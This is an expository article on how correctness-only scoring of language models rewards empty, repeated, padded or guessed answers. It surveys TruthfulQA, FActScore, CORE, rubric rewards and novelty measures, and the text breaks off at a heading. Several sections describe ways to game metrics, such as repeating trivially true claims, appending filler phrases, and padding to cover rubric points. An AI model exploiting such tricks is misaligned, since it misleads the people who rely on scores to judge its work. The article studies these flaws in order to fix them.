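# Scoring novelty only among correct answers, and how correctness-only scoring favours the dullest one

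## Why can a correct answer still be a poor one?

Correctness-only scoring gives credit for a right answer, gives none for a wrong one, and ignores every other quality. Developers of language models, which write text by repeatedly choosing a likely next word, rely on it heavily. They use it to evaluate finished models and to train models by reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts a task and a numerical reward makes its better attempts more probable next time. Developers like it because a right-or-wrong score is easy to compute and discourages the models' best-known fault, which is writing fluent but false statements.

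If answers are scored only on correctness, "Some number of people live in Canada" earns full marks, and so does the thousandth copy of a proof that every textbook contains. A system tuned hard to maximise that score may drift towards answers that are true but of little use to anybody. One proposed repair is a correctness gate, which gives credit for novelty only to answers already judged correct. Whether this can work depends on how we distinguish new, surprising, informative and interesting answers, which ordinary speech does not clearly separate.

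### Checking one answer, or many

A verifier is whatever decides whether an output is correct, such as the quizmaster with the answer sheet in a pub quiz. For a language model, it may be a proof checker, which tests every step of a formal proof, or a set of unit tests, which run code on chosen inputs and compare the results with the expected ones. It may also be a reference answer, a fact-checking pipeline or a judge.

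Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, used unit tests to check programs written by Codex, a model that OpenAI had trained on public code from GitHub. They wrote the 164 programming problems in their test set, HumanEval, by hand, with an average of 7.7 tests each. Earlier evaluations had mostly compared a program's text with a reference solution, but a program can work while looking nothing like the reference. When Chen and colleagues scored Codex's programs by textual similarity, the scores of correct and incorrect programs overlapped heavily. Tests accept any working program, however odd, so a correctness-only score permits novelty but gives an unusual program no more credit than a conventional one.

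A verifier also certifies only what it checks. *Is Your Code Generated by ChatGPT Really Correct?* (2023) gave HumanEval 80 times as many tests and repaired some faulty reference solutions. Almost every score fell, by up to 23.1% when a model had one attempt at each problem and by up to 28.9% when it had a hundred. Some programs that had counted as correct were wrong. "Correct" in this field means "passed the verifier", and that difference matters for any proposal to reward unusual answers that pass.

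A language model usually picks each word partly at random, so the same question can bring different answers on different occasions. Sampling several answers is like having every member of the quiz team write on a separate slip before anyone confers. Pass@k is the probability that at least one of k sampled attempts is correct. To estimate it, Chen and colleagues drew n samples for each problem (200 in their case), counted the number c that passed, and computed

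pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k),

averaged over the problems, where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. Suppose five team members write slips and two slips are right. There are ten possible pairs of slips, and three of those pairs contain no right answer, so pass@2 is 0.7. The tempting shortcut, 1 − (1 − 0.4)², gives 0.64, and Chen and colleagues show that this kind of estimate is biased.

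Codex solved 28.8% of the problems with one sample each and 70.2% with a hundred. More attempts also favoured a higher temperature, which makes a model's choices more varied. For one mid-sized model, the best temperature was 0.2 for a single attempt and 0.8 for a hundred, which Chen and colleagues attributed to the greater diversity of the samples. Pass@k therefore rewards diversity only as a way to reach a first correct program, and a hundred different working programs score the same as one.

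### Surprising, informative, new, interesting

Surprisal is the negative logarithm of the probability that a model gave to an output or claim, so a less probable output has a higher surprisal. Asked to name a mammal, a model might say "dog" with probability 1/2 and "pangolin" with probability 1/1024. In base 2, "dog" then has one bit of surprisal and "pangolin" has ten. A wrong answer, such as "lizard", could have a higher surprisal than either.

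Low surprisal and correctness do tend to go together, though. Chen and colleagues further trained a version of Codex, called Codex-S, on correctly written functions. It solved 37.7% of the problems with a single sample. When they drew a hundred samples and kept the least surprising one, meaning the one with the highest average log-probability per token (a word or piece of a word), the figure rose to 44.5%. Anyone who must give one answer without a verifier, and cares only about being right, therefore has a reason to give the most expected one. But at least one of the hundred samples passed the tests on 77.5% of the problems, so on about a third of the problems the most expected program failed and a less expected one worked.

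The informativeness of a claim is how many possibilities it rules out if it is true. "It will rain tomorrow afternoon" is more informative than "it will rain some time this year". An answer can be highly informative and still have almost no surprisal. For example, answering "Paris" when asked for the capital of France rules out every other city, but any competent model gives that answer a probability near 1.

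Novelty is how much an output differs from a stated reference set, the collection it is compared with. A stew may be new to a family even though the recipe came from a cookbook, so a claim of novelty means little without a reference set. For a language model, the reference set might be its training data, the known solutions to a problem, the published literature, or the model's own other answers.

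Diversity is how much the answers in a set differ from one another, so a single answer can't be diverse. A cook who invents a dish and serves it seven nights in a row has made something novel, but the week's dinners aren't diverse. Seven different dinners from grandmother's recipe book would be diverse without being novel.

Interestingness is whether people who know the field would judge a true and new result worth having. A correct count of the bricks in the town hall would be new and would rule out every other number, but it would interest almost no one. Interestingness is the hardest of these qualities to turn into a formula because its definition depends on expert judgement.

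### Why the weakest claim wins

The central argument relies on the fact that a claim can't be more probable than another claim it implies, because the second is true whenever the first is. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Utility Arguments for Epistemic Norms* (2011) illustrates this with George Eliot. It is irrational to be more confident that she wrote more than six novels than that she wrote more than five, because anyone who wrote more than six also wrote more than five.

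Suppose a writer gets one point for a true statement and nothing otherwise. The expected score of a statement is then the probability that it is true. Weakening the statement never lowers that score and usually raises it. A statement that rules out nothing is certain to be true, so it has the highest expected score.

In an invented example, a writer has to say where a physicist was born. On the evidence, "in Europe" has a 0.99 probability of being correct, "in Germany" 0.90 and "in Ulm" 0.60. Under correctness-only scoring, the writer should choose "in Europe" from these three, and "somewhere" would be better still because it is certain to be correct, but neither answer would be much use to a reader.

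Philosophers worked on this problem long before anyone trained a language model. Isaac Levi, an American philosopher, proposed in *Gambling with Truth* (1967) to treat the acceptance of a conclusion as a decision, with gains and losses like any other. *The value of truth and the value of information* (2006) identifies truth and information as the two basic values in his theory of knowledge. The rule itself appears in Olsson (2006), in *Potential Answers*, in the following form. The expected value of accepting a claim h is a weighted average of its probability and its content,

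αP(h) + (1 − α)(1 − M(h)),

where M(h) is, roughly, the share of the possibilities that h leaves open. Dividing by α and subtracting a constant changes no ranking, and it leaves something simpler:

P(h) − q·M(h), with q = (1 − α)/α.

Levi calls q the inquirer's boldness. When q is 0, content has no weight and the rule reduces to correctness-only scoring. Olsson describes such an inquirer as an inductive sceptic, who never goes beyond what he already believes. Levi also requires that q be at most 1, so that contradicting oneself never scores higher than adding nothing to one's beliefs. A contradiction has zero probability and leaves no possibility open, so its value is 0, while adding nothing has the value 1 − q.

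The shares of possibilities in the physicist's case are invented too: 0.5 for Europe, 0.1 for Germany and 0.001 for Ulm.

| Claim | P | M | Value at q = 0 | Value at q = 0.5 | Value at q = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Born somewhere | 1.00 | 1.000 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.00 |
| Born in Europe | 0.99 | 0.500 | 0.99 | 0.74 | 0.49 |
| Born in Germany | 0.90 | 0.100 | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.80 |
| Born in Ulm | 0.60 | 0.001 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 |

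At q = 0.5, "in Germany" scores highest, and it overtakes "in Europe" as soon as q passes 0.225. At these probabilities, "in Ulm" would score highest only with a q above 3, far beyond Levi's limit. "In Germany" already excludes nine tenths of the possibilities, so "in Ulm" can add only a little content, which is not enough to make up for the 0.30 drop in probability. If better evidence raised the probability of Ulm above about 0.85 while the other numbers stayed the same, "in Ulm" would score highest at q = 0.5. This seems right, because an answer should be as specific as the evidence supports.

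Olsson's example shows that the choice can depend on boldness alone. A liquid will turn red, white or blue after a reaction, with probabilities of 0.9, 0.09 and (by subtraction) 0.01, and each colour counts as a third of the possibilities. At q = 0.3, "red" is worth 0.80 and "red or white" 0.79. At q = 0.2, "red or white" is worth more. The switch comes at q = 0.27, where white's probability, 0.09, equals q times its one-third share. In general, a possibility stays on the list only if its probability exceeds q times its share. Olsson adds that the less bold inquirer, left with "red or white", may now be tempted to run the experiment, which is an alternative to choosing a better balance between truth and content.

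### Disputes about the trade-off

Olsson agrees with the arithmetic but objects to Levi's habit of calling every option a potential answer to the question. Someone who asks what colour the liquid will be wants a colour. "Red or white" answers a more modest question, about the strongest conclusion that the evidence now allows. It is still a step towards the original answer because it excludes blue, whereas "red, white or blue" makes no progress. This distinction is useful for judging machine answers because it separates vague answers from empty ones, and a scorer that checks only for truth ranks the empty answer highest.

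Ordinary speakers behave differently from that scorer. Dorst and Mandelkern (2021), in *Good Guesses*, argue that people who guess trade accuracy against informativity. In a shorter piece on the same work, Dorst and Mandelkern (2022) imagine a student, Latif, with offers from four law schools. Of past applicants with the same choices, 38% went to Yale, 30% to Harvard, 20% to Stanford and 12% to NYU. "Yale" is a natural guess about where Latif will go, and so is "either Yale or Harvard". "Not Yale" sounds bizarre, though at 62% it is much more likely to be true than "Yale". "Yale, Stanford, or NYU" also sounds wrong, though at 70% it is slightly more likely than "Yale or Harvard".

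The exact formula for the trade-off is less settled. If each school counts as a quarter of the possibilities, Levi's rule correctly rejects both of the odd guesses. But with q at most 1, it never recommends plain "Yale" either, since adding Harvard always gains more probability than it loses in content. This may not be a serious objection, because Levi was writing about what to believe, and a guess commits the speaker to less. Skipper, in *Good Guesses as Accuracy-Specificity Tradeoffs*, argues that the formula Dorst and Mandelkern prefer violates some plausible constraints on good guesses. Linnemann and Azhar (2024), in *Better permissible guesses*, offer an account that doesn't use this decision-theoretic approach. All of them keep both probability and content but disagree about how to combine them.

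People's preference for informative answers can also lead to mistakes. Psychologists have found that people sometimes rank a conjunction ("A and B") as more probable than one of its parts, which violates the George Eliot rule. Dorst and Mandelkern suggest that the same trade-off helps to explain this mistake. If they are right, people can make the opposite error from the scorer's and treat a more detailed story as more likely.

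### Interesting truth

The philosopher of science Karl Popper valued content even more than Levi did. "We want more than mere truth: what we look for is interesting truth", he wrote in *Conjectures and Refutations* (first published in 1963; 1989 edition). He meant truth that is hard to come by and, in the natural sciences (as distinct from mathematics), has a high degree of explanatory power. According to *A Critique of Popper’s Views on Scientific Method*, he thought scientists should pursue this aim by proposing improbable conjectures with great content and then trying to overthrow them with the severest tests they can devise. On this view, the best theory at any moment is the one with the most content among those that have best withstood the tests.

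Levi's rule adds content to probability before anyone knows the truth. Popper's method is much closer to a correctness gate, because it tests conjectures first and then ranks the survivors by content. It tolerates a very high failure rate among conjectures, which is fine in a laboratory, where false conjectures are rejected before anyone relies on them. The same tolerance would be a poor policy for an encyclopedia, or for any system whose users read the conjectures but never see the tests.

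Psychologists who study creativity arrived at a similar pair of requirements. The "standard definition of creativity", as Runco and Jaeger (2012) call it, requires both originality and effectiveness. *Analyzing Ambiguity in the Standard Definition of Creativity* describes this definition as relatively consensual, despite the ambiguities it analyzes. Researchers who want language models to propose scientific hypotheses have adopted the idea. In their survey *Large Language Models for Scientific Idea Generation*, Shahhosseini, Marioriyad and colleagues (2025) say that novelty without value gives arbitrary or incoherent ideas, while value without novelty gives incremental or redundant ones. They also find that a large body of work makes models more reliable, but much less aims at novelty. Methods that aim at novelty often do well in storytelling but struggle in science, where ideas have to fit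 the facts.

### Two mechanisms

Correctness-only scoring can lead to dull answers in two ways, and it is a mistake to treat them as one problem.

The first is retreat under uncertainty, where a writer who isn't sure of the town names the continent instead. Scoring only for correctness encourages this, because the weaker claim has the higher expected score. The incentive exists only when the writer has some doubt about the stronger claim and is free to choose how much to say. An examiner who holds the reference answer "Ulm" and marks "in Europe" as wrong removes that freedom, and with it most of the temptation. A fact-checker who asks only whether each sentence in a free-form biography is true leaves the writer free to retreat, and in practice evaluators have ended up giving high marks to answers with almost no content.

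The second is indifference among answers that are all known to be correct. A theorem may have thirty valid proofs, and a proof checker accepts every one. The score favours none of them, not even the dullest, so the choice most likely depends on what the model already tended to produce. A model that gives the same textbook proof every time loses no points. Similarly, if the writer were certain of Ulm, "in Ulm", "in Germany" and "in Europe" would all score exactly 1, and the score would give no reason to be either vaguer or more specific.

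The remedies affect accuracy differently. To discourage retreat, one can reward content, but any such reward leads to some error. For example, moving from "in Europe" to "in Germany" raises the writer's chance of being wrong from 1 in 100 to 10 in 100, though the added detail may well justify the risk. To counter indifference, one can reward novelty only in verified answers, which need not reduce accuracy if the verifier is sound. HumanEval's original tests passed some wrong programs, so a bonus for unusual programs that passed would have gone to some that were unusual because they were wrong.

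Novelty has no place in some tasks. A nurse who asks for the dose of a drug, or a student who asks for the date of a treaty, wants the answer that everyone else gets, and a different answer is almost certainly a mistake. Informativeness still matters, though. "Less than a kilogram" is true of nearly any dose, but it is useless to the nurse. These tasks call for a specific answer when the evidence supports one, and otherwise for admitting doubt and checking a reference book.

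## Which evaluations have rewarded empty or repeated answers?

Several published evaluations have given high scores to answers that contain almost no information. Some designers found this fault before release by scoring the emptiest answer they could think of, and added a second score to correct it. In other evaluations, later researchers found the fault. Some scoring rules have the opposite faults and reward reckless guessing or padding.

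### "I don't know" and "ok"

In *Towards a Human-like Open-Domain Chatbot* (2020), Adiwardana, Luong and colleagues at Google presented Meena, a chatbot trained on 40 billion words of public social-media conversation. To compare it with other chatbots, they asked crowd workers whether each reply made sense in context. A reply failed if it was confusing, illogical, out of context or factually wrong. To show what this question misses, they also wrote GenericBot, which answers every question with "I don't know" and every statement with "ok".

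The workers labelled 70% of GenericBot's replies sensible on a fixed set of 1,477 short conversations. DialoGPT, a neural chatbot from Microsoft, scored 62%, although it was clearly better at conversation.

The Google team therefore added a second question, about whether a sensible reply was also specific to the conversation. If someone says "I love tennis", the reply "That's nice" makes sense but would fit dozens of other conversations, while a reply about Roger Federer would not. None of GenericBot's replies were specific, compared with 39% of DialoGPT's. Adiwardana and colleagues averaged the percentages of sensible and specific replies and called the result the sensibleness and specificity average. It was 35% for GenericBot and 51% for DialoGPT.

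A reply that didn't make sense was automatically marked as not specific, so it earned nothing. This works like a correctness gate, with specificity in place of novelty. The plain average of the two scores is a weaker choice, because it still gives GenericBot 35% even though none of its replies counted as specific. Specificity alone would have given it zero, and would still have credited only replies that made sense. But a good conversation doesn't need every reply to be specific. People made sense 97% of the time and averaged 86% overall, so only about three quarters of their replies were specific.

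Two details weaken the comparison a little. The workers agreed less about specificity (66%) than about sense (76%). DialoGPT also had to run without its re-ranking step, which uses mutual information to avoid dull replies, because Microsoft hadn't released the model that the step needs. DialoGPT's 39% may therefore be too low. Scoring a deliberately useless system takes almost no effort, and it would have exposed several of the later faults as well.

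### When "no comment" is a perfect answer

*TruthfulQA* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2021) is a set of 817 questions, such as what happens if you smash a mirror, that some people answer wrongly because of a popular misconception. It counts an answer as truthful if the answer asserts nothing false. Lin, Hilton and Evans point out that a model could then get a perfect score for truthfulness by answering "No comment" every time, so they also score whether each answer is informative.

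TruthfulQA's marking guide gives the full truth score of 1.0 to "I have no comment" and to the tautology "You smash a mirror". "The mirror will shatter into a million pieces" gets 0.9, because it is only mostly true. The published percentages count any score of 0.5 or more as true, which removes this difference, but the more useful answer still never scores higher.

Lin and colleagues tested four families of language model, and their best-known finding was that larger models were generally less truthful. Their full results show that in every family the smallest model gave a larger share of true answers than the largest, but the largest gave a larger share of answers that were both true and informative.

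| Family | Smallest model: true | Largest model: true | Smallest model: true and informative | Largest model: true and informative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 37.0% | 20.4% | 14.2% | 18.2% |
| GPT-Neo/J | 43.6% | 26.8% | 10.3% | 18.2% |
| GPT-2 | 35.4% | 29.3% | 12.4% | 20.8% |
| UnifiedQA | 58.0% | 54.0% | 8.0% | 19.1% |

The small models owed much of their apparent truthfulness to answers with no useful content. The smallest UnifiedQA model gave true answers 58.0% of the time, almost matching the 58.1% of the most truthful system in the study, but only 8% of its answers were both true and informative. The large models answered more of the questions, which produced more correct answers but also more false statements.

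The most truthful system was the largest GPT-3 model with a prompt that told it to be truthful. That prompt raised its share of true answers from 20.4% to 58.1%, but its share of true and informative answers rose only from 18.2% to 21.4%. Almost all of the gain was in answers that avoided the question. The prompt was still useful, because the share of informative but false answers, which are the most likely to mislead people, fell from about 79% to 42%. Someone asking whether coughing can stop a heart attack is safer with "no comment" than with a confident yes. The truth score measures this benefit correctly, but it is a mistake to read it as a measure of knowledge.

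TruthfulQA also accepts answers at several levels of detail. When it asks where Walt Disney's body is, the listed true answers include Forest Lawn Memorial Park, Glendale (California), and just the U.S. All three get the same truth score, so the score doesn't reward a model for naming the cemetery.

Models have changed a good deal since 2021, and Lin and colleagues have added results for newer systems. The largest of these were again becoming more truthful with size, but they still performed far worse than humans, especially at giving answers that were both true and informative. The human participant gave true answers to 94% of the questions and answers that were both true and informative to 87%.

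### Counting the true claims

A biography can contain both true and false claims, so a single verdict of true or false is too crude. Evaluators now commonly use decompose-then-verify. A language model breaks the text into short claims, usually sentence by sentence, and a second step checks each claim against a trusted source, such as Wikipedia. The score, called factual precision, is the share of claims that the source supports. FActScore, which Sewon Min and colleagues introduced in 2023, is the best-known version.

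Factual precision is the share of an answer's claims that are true, so adding a claim raises the expected score whenever that claim is more likely to be true than the current share. If 27 of the 50 claims in a biography are true, it scores 54%. Adding 50 obviously true claims would raise the score to 77%, even if the writer knew nothing more about the person.

*CORE* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) describes two ways to exploit correctness-only scoring. A model can state things that are true of practically anyone, or it can repeat and paraphrase its highest-confidence claim. A biography of Joe Biden that says ten times that he is human would get a perfect score. Evaluators often add a penalty for short answers, but trivia can make an answer long enough to avoid it.

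The usual procedure finds the claims in an answer and then checks them. Jiang and colleagues propose a fix called CORE, which goes between these two steps and chooses which claims to check. Suppose an answer about Marie Curie makes five claims: that she was a person, a scientist and a physicist, that she was born in Warsaw, and that she won three Nobel Prizes. The last is false, since she won two, so the ordinary score is 80%. If the answer also repeated ten more times that she was a person, the score would rise to 93%.

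CORE begins with a list of claims that are very likely to be true of any subject in the domain. For biographies, these might be that the subject is a person, exists, breathes or is famous. The user can write the list or ask a language model for one. Each claim c in the answer then gets a weight,

w(c) = min over h of −log P(c | h),

where h runs over the list and a separate model estimates the probabilities. The weight is the claim's surprisal to someone who already knows one of the obvious things, and the formula takes whichever obvious thing makes the claim least surprising. That Curie was a person follows directly from the list, so CORE drops that claim, along with its ten copies.

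Next, CORE looks for pairs of claims in which one entails the other. Anyone who is a physicist is a scientist, so at most one of those two claims may stay. To guard against errors in the first step, CORE also requires that a set share of the selected claims follow from the sentences they came from. An optimisation program then picks, from the selections that meet these conditions, the one with the highest total weight. It keeps "physicist", which is more surprising than "scientist", along with the claims about Warsaw and the three Nobel Prizes. Two of the three claims pass the fact-check, so the answer scores 67% however often it repeats itself.

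The weights also stop a writer from hedging by listing every possibility. If an answer says that a coin landed heads and tails, splitting it into two claims would give it a score of 50%, because one of them must be true. CORE selects the combined claim instead because it is so improbable, and the answer scores zero because that claim is false.

To see how much the ordinary score could be inflated, Jiang and colleagues wrote a few uninformative biographies and a few repetitive ones by hand. They had Mistral-7B, a small open model, produce many more in the same styles, then trained copies of the model on them. They gave these copies the same plain request for a biography as they gave the original model.

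| Subject and base metric | CORE | Normal | Uninformative | Repetitive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biographies, FActScore | without | 54.0% | 83.0% | 78.0% |
| | with | 49.6% | 36.2% | 21.9% |
| Culture, FActScore | without | 81.5% | 88.7% | 87.9% |
| | with | 79.7% | 40.4% | 26.4% |
| Geography, FActScore | without | 79.9% | 86.7% | 84.9% |
| | with | 78.3% | 53.7% | 32.7% |
| Medicine, SAFE | without | 83.4% | 83.6% | 87.3% |
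| | with | 71.3% | 4.2% | 1.8% |

SAFE, the base metric for the medical questions, checks claims against search results instead of Wikipedia pages. Both kinds of bad writing score higher than the normal text in every row without CORE, and lower in every row with it. GPT-2, a much weaker and older model, was also trained in the uninformative style. Its biographies then scored 82.2% on FActScore, 28 points more than Mistral's normal ones, but only 0.7% with CORE.

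Filler could also hide real errors. Jiang and colleagues took ordinary biographies, falsified about half of the true claims in them, and appended sentences from the trained models. With enough of these sentences, the falsified biographies scored higher than the unfalsified ones on FActScore, but they never did with CORE.

These experiments prove that a model can score highly on FActScore while writing almost nothing of substance. Jiang and colleagues deliberately trained for dullness, so the experiments don't show that a model trained to raise its FActScore would become dull on its own. The danger is realistic, though, because other researchers have already optimised models against similar metrics.

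CORE also leaves part of the problem unsolved. It uses surprisal only to select which claims count, then weights the selected claims equally, so an answer with a single true, slightly unusual claim would score 100%. In geography, uninformative text still scored 53.7%. Ordinary medical answers lost 12 points, and some of that loss may come from errors in the models CORE relies on.

### Filler with no content at all

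In *Do Automatic Factuality Metrics Measure Factuality?*, Ramprasad and Wallace (2024) tested six metrics that score whether a summary agrees with its source document, and found that even phrases with no factual content affect the scores from most of them.

They collected the summaries that each metric scored highest and looked for word pairs that were especially common in them. From these they chose the fragment "the document discusses". They also wrote a sentence asserting that the summary follows from the document. Adding such phrases to a summary raised most of the scores by 0.1 to 0.15, about as much as correcting factual errors did. In one example, which they admit they picked for effect, the score of a false-sounding claim about water's "structural memory" rose from 0.005 to 0.49 when the fragment followed it.

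FActScore's factual precision goes up because trivial claims are true and the formula includes them in its average. The cause is different in the metrics that Ramprasad and Wallace tested. There, models trained on examples seem to have learned superficial signs of a good summary, which CORE's calculation wouldn't fix.

GPT-4o-mini, a general language model, was largely immune when Ramprasad and Wallace simply asked it to rate the summary, but it relied on its own knowledge instead of the document. When the source agreed with common knowledge, it rated an unsupported summary above a supported one in 0.2% of cases. This rose to about 3% when the documents were altered to contradict common knowledge. The bias is most likely to lower the rating of a summary that faithfully reports something unexpected.

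### Deleting the answer without losing marks

CORE gives more weight to surprising claims, but these may be irrelevant to the question. In an answer about which tribe Geronimo belonged to, the name of his dentist would carry a high weight. Wanner, Azzopardi and colleagues (2025), in *All Claims Are Equal, but Some Claims Are More Equal Than Others*, therefore look at importance instead.

GPT-4o wrote paragraph-long answers to 6,733 questions. Each answer had two altered copies, one without the most important piece of information and one with that piece falsified. If the question was how many planets there are, the copy with the omission might name all of them but never say "eight". The following results are for questions with one definite answer.

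| Metric | Original | Key fact missing | Key fact wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| FActScore | 82.6% | 82.8% | 76.6% |
| Precision on vital claims | 72.8% | 72.2% | 48.7% |
| Recall of vital facts | 52.4% | 27.5% | 36.7% |

Deleting the answer to the question had no real effect on FActScore. Falsifying the answer lowered the score by only six points, because the average response contained about 22 claims and the answer was one or two of them.

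Wanner and colleagues' new metrics, called VITAL, use a language model to label each claim as vital, okay or less important for the question. Counting only the vital claims penalises a false answer much more heavily, but it doesn't penalise a missing one, because precision measures only what the response contains. Detecting an omission requires a list of what a good response should contain. Recall, the share of that list which the response covers, fell by almost half when the key fact was missing.

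VITAL works less well for detecting individual falsified responses. On the same questions, it flagged at least one unsupported vital claim in 90% of the falsified responses, but also in 45% of the originals. Some of the claims flagged in the originals may be real mistakes by GPT-4o. VITAL also works less well for open requests such as "Tell me about George Washington", where no single fact is clearly the most important.

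A cheaper way to discourage short answers is to ask for a certain number of true claims without saying which ones. SAFE has an option like this. Its user chooses a number K, and a response reaches full recall once it contains K supported facts. The combined score, F1@K, is the harmonic mean of precision and this recall (an average that stays low if either part is low). As long as the number of true claims S is no greater than K, the formula simplifies to

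F1@K = 2S / (n + K),

where n is again the total number of claims. It follows that another claim raises the expected score whenever its probability of being true is more than half the present score. Take a K of 40 and an answer with ten claims, all true. Its score is 0.4, so the writer gains by adding anything with more than a 20% chance of being right. Trivia does better still, and forty paraphrases of one fact would earn full marks unless some earlier step removed them. F1@K therefore cures brevity, but not emptiness or repetition, and at low scores it encourages guessing. Once a response has K true facts, recall can't rise any further and the incentive is the same as for plain precision.

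Some recent benchmarks still use precision alone for some tasks. *Precise Information Control in Long-Form Text Generation* (He, Yen and colleagues, 2025) presents PIC-Bench, in which a model gets a list of claims and must write a text that adds nothing to them. Six of the eight tasks require every claim to appear and use F1. The other two, a summarisation task and a question-answering task with long documents, allow omissions and use only precision, so a response that copied a single sentence from the list would get a perfect score. He and colleagues chose this deliberately, since a summary has to leave things out, and they say that users should measure separately whether a response follows the instruction. That is reasonable as long as people report both scores, because precision alone would reward a model for leaving out nearly everything.

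### Guessing

Correctness-only scoring has the opposite effect on questions with one accepted answer. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked a leading open model for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts, it gave three different dates, all wrong.

Kalai and colleagues trace such errors partly to the first stage of training, in which a model learns to imitate a large body of text. If a fifth of the birthdays in that text appear only once, they expect the model to get at least a fifth of birthdays wrong. They argue that these errors survive because of how developers score models afterwards. Most benchmarks score only correctness, so "I don't know" earns no more than a wrong answer. A model that admits its doubts will therefore score lower than an otherwise identical model that always guesses. The guesses also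 tend to be specific, such as "September 30", because "some time in autumn" would earn nothing.

This seems to contradict TruthfulQA, where saying nothing was the winning strategy, but a single formula covers both. Suppose a test gives c points for a correct answer, a for abstaining and w for a wrong answer. Answering has the higher expected score when the probability of being right is greater than

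(a − w) / (c − w).

In the usual benchmark, c is 1 and the other two are 0, so the threshold is 0 and any guess is worth making. TruthfulQA's truth score also gives 1 for abstaining, so the threshold is 1 and answering never scores higher than abstaining. If abstaining earned nothing and each mistake lost one point, the threshold would be one half. Deducting three points per mistake would raise it to three quarters.

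Kalai and colleagues want developers to change how the main benchmarks are scored, because they think adding a few tests for false statements won't be enough while all the others reward guessing. Their argument is about incentives, so how much it explains depends on how hard developers tune their models to those benchmarks. It explains why the same model may be evasive in one setting and overconfident in another.

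### Padding

Many tasks, such as giving medical advice, have no single right answer. Developers have begun to train models for these tasks with rubrics, which are lists of points that a good response should contain. A language model grades each response, and the reward is the weighted share of the points that the response covers. This reward measures recall, so it does not penalize a response for including too much.

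Ryu, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Eat Your Precision*, trained a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, on about 12,500 medical questions with this reward. Coverage of the rubrics rose from 22.6% to 35.7%, but the responses became almost four times as long. Precision, here the share of sentences that were necessary and factually correct, fell from 46.6% to 25.5%. GPT-5.4, a stronger model, compared the trained model's responses with the original model's without seeing the rubrics, and preferred the trained model's 3.1% of the time.

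Unlike the dull biographies in the CORE experiments, nobody had trained for this drift. The lists help to explain it, because about 90% of their points require something to be present and fewer than 9% require something to be absent. The trained model satisfied more of the first kind and slightly fewer of the second.

Adding two general points to every rubric, that all content should be necessary and that it should be correct, made little difference. Precision was 27.6% and the model won 4.3% of comparisons. Presumably two points have little effect when the rubric already has many others.

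As a remedy, Ryu and colleagues propose rewarding the harmonic mean of coverage and precision. The grader splits a response into units of about one sentence. Each point in the rubric is worth one credit, split equally among the units that address it, so if five sentences make the same point, each gets a fifth. A unit whose total credit falls below a threshold counts as unnecessary and lowers precision. With this reward, coverage was 32.5%, precision rose to 53.2%, and the model won 68.0% of comparisons with its original version. Its responses were less than half as long as those of the model trained for coverage alone.

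When a plain average replaced the harmonic mean, coverage fell to 26.2% and precision rose slightly, to 55.3%, because high precision could make up for low coverage. Google's average of sensibleness and specificity has the same weakness.

The size of the problem also depends on the subject. On science questions, training for coverage made responses only about 1.7 times as long, and the trained model won 38.6% of comparisons. Language models made all of these judgements, and the grader used in training agreed only moderately with stronger models about which sentences were necessary.

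### Which way each rule pushes

The rules differ in when adding one more claim raises a writer's expected score. In the table, p is the probability that the claim is true.

| Scoring rule | When adding the claim raises the expected score | What it encourages |
|---|---|---|
| No false statement anywhere | Never | Silence and tautology |
| Share of claims that are true | p is above the present score | Obvious and repeated claims |
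| F1@K, below K true claims | p is above half the present score | Length, with trivia and some guesses |
| One exact answer, no penalty for error | p is above zero, if the alternative is a blank | Bold, specific guesses |
| Share of rubric points covered | The claim has any chance of covering another point | Padding |

Checking facts more accurately wouldn't remove any of these incentives, because a perfect fact-checker would still approve ten statements that Joe Biden is human. Requiring specific answers helps only if the scoring also penalises mistakes, and requiring complete answers needs a matching penalty for unnecessary text.

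Repetition needs its own remedy because each copy of a true claim is as true as the original. CORE removes the copies, and the reward from Ryu and colleagues divides the credit among them. Both methods compare the claims in a response with one another. CORE also compares them with a short list of things everybody knows, in effect a very small reference set.

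## How is novelty measured, and what do the measures miss?

Most measures of novelty compare an output with a much larger set than CORE's short list, such as a model's training data or the published literature, and the choice of set can determine whether the output counts as new. Measures also differ in whether they compare phrases, whole texts or proof strategies, and an output can be new at one of these levels but not at another.

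### Phrases missing from the training data

An n-gram is a run of n consecutive words. To measure novelty with n-grams, a program looks up each run from a model's output in the model's training data and reports the share that never occurs there. *Beyond Memorization* (Padmakumar, Chen and colleagues, 2025) used runs of four, five and six words, because the training data contain nearly all shorter runs and almost none of the longer ones. It tested OLMo and Pythia, two model families whose training data are public. Outsiders can't calculate this for a model such as GPT-5, because OpenAI hasn't released the training data.

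One task, MacGyver, asks for a way to solve a practical problem with a few everyday objects. GPT-4o rated the quality of each solution from 0 to 1.

| Source of the solutions | Quality | Five-word runs not in OLMo's training data |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | 0.28 | 50.5% |
| OLMo-7B | 0.46 | 52.0% |
| OLMo-7B-Instruct | 0.62 | 55.9% |
| Reference solutions | 0.91 | 60.1% |

The larger OLMo model wrote much better solutions than the smaller one, but the share of word sequences not seen in training hardly changed. When Padmakumar and colleagues raised the temperature, that share kept growing even after quality had begun to fall. They therefore take the harmonic mean of originality and quality.

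The result also depends on which model's training data the program searches. The same reference solutions are 60.1% unseen when it searches OLMo's data and 74.8% unseen when it searches Pythia's. Padmakumar and colleagues found that OLMo wrote more original text after its developers trained it to follow instructions. Earlier researchers had found that such training made models less original, but they had searched a large collection of web text instead of the models' own training data. Padmakumar and colleagues suggest that this difference in data explains the disagreement, though they could compare only one pair of models.

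Professional writers don't find most phrases with high n-gram novelty creative. Saakyan, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Death of the Novel(ty)*, paid 26 of them to read short passages of fiction by people and by models, and to rate individual expressions. An expression counted as creative if it was original, made sense on its own and fitted its context. Expressions with higher n-gram novelty were more likely to be rated creative, but the writers still rejected about 91% of those in the top quarter, including GPT-5's description of a whisper that "embarrassed the chairs". They also rated some ordinary wording creative, such as "That's the bottom of the heart, where blood gathers". About a quarter of the creative expressions had below-average n-gram novelty.

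The more unusual OLMo's wording was, the less likely it was to fit the context, while human writing showed no such pattern. Rewarding a model like OLMo for unseen phrases would therefore probably produce more phrases that don't fit.

### One extra carbon atom

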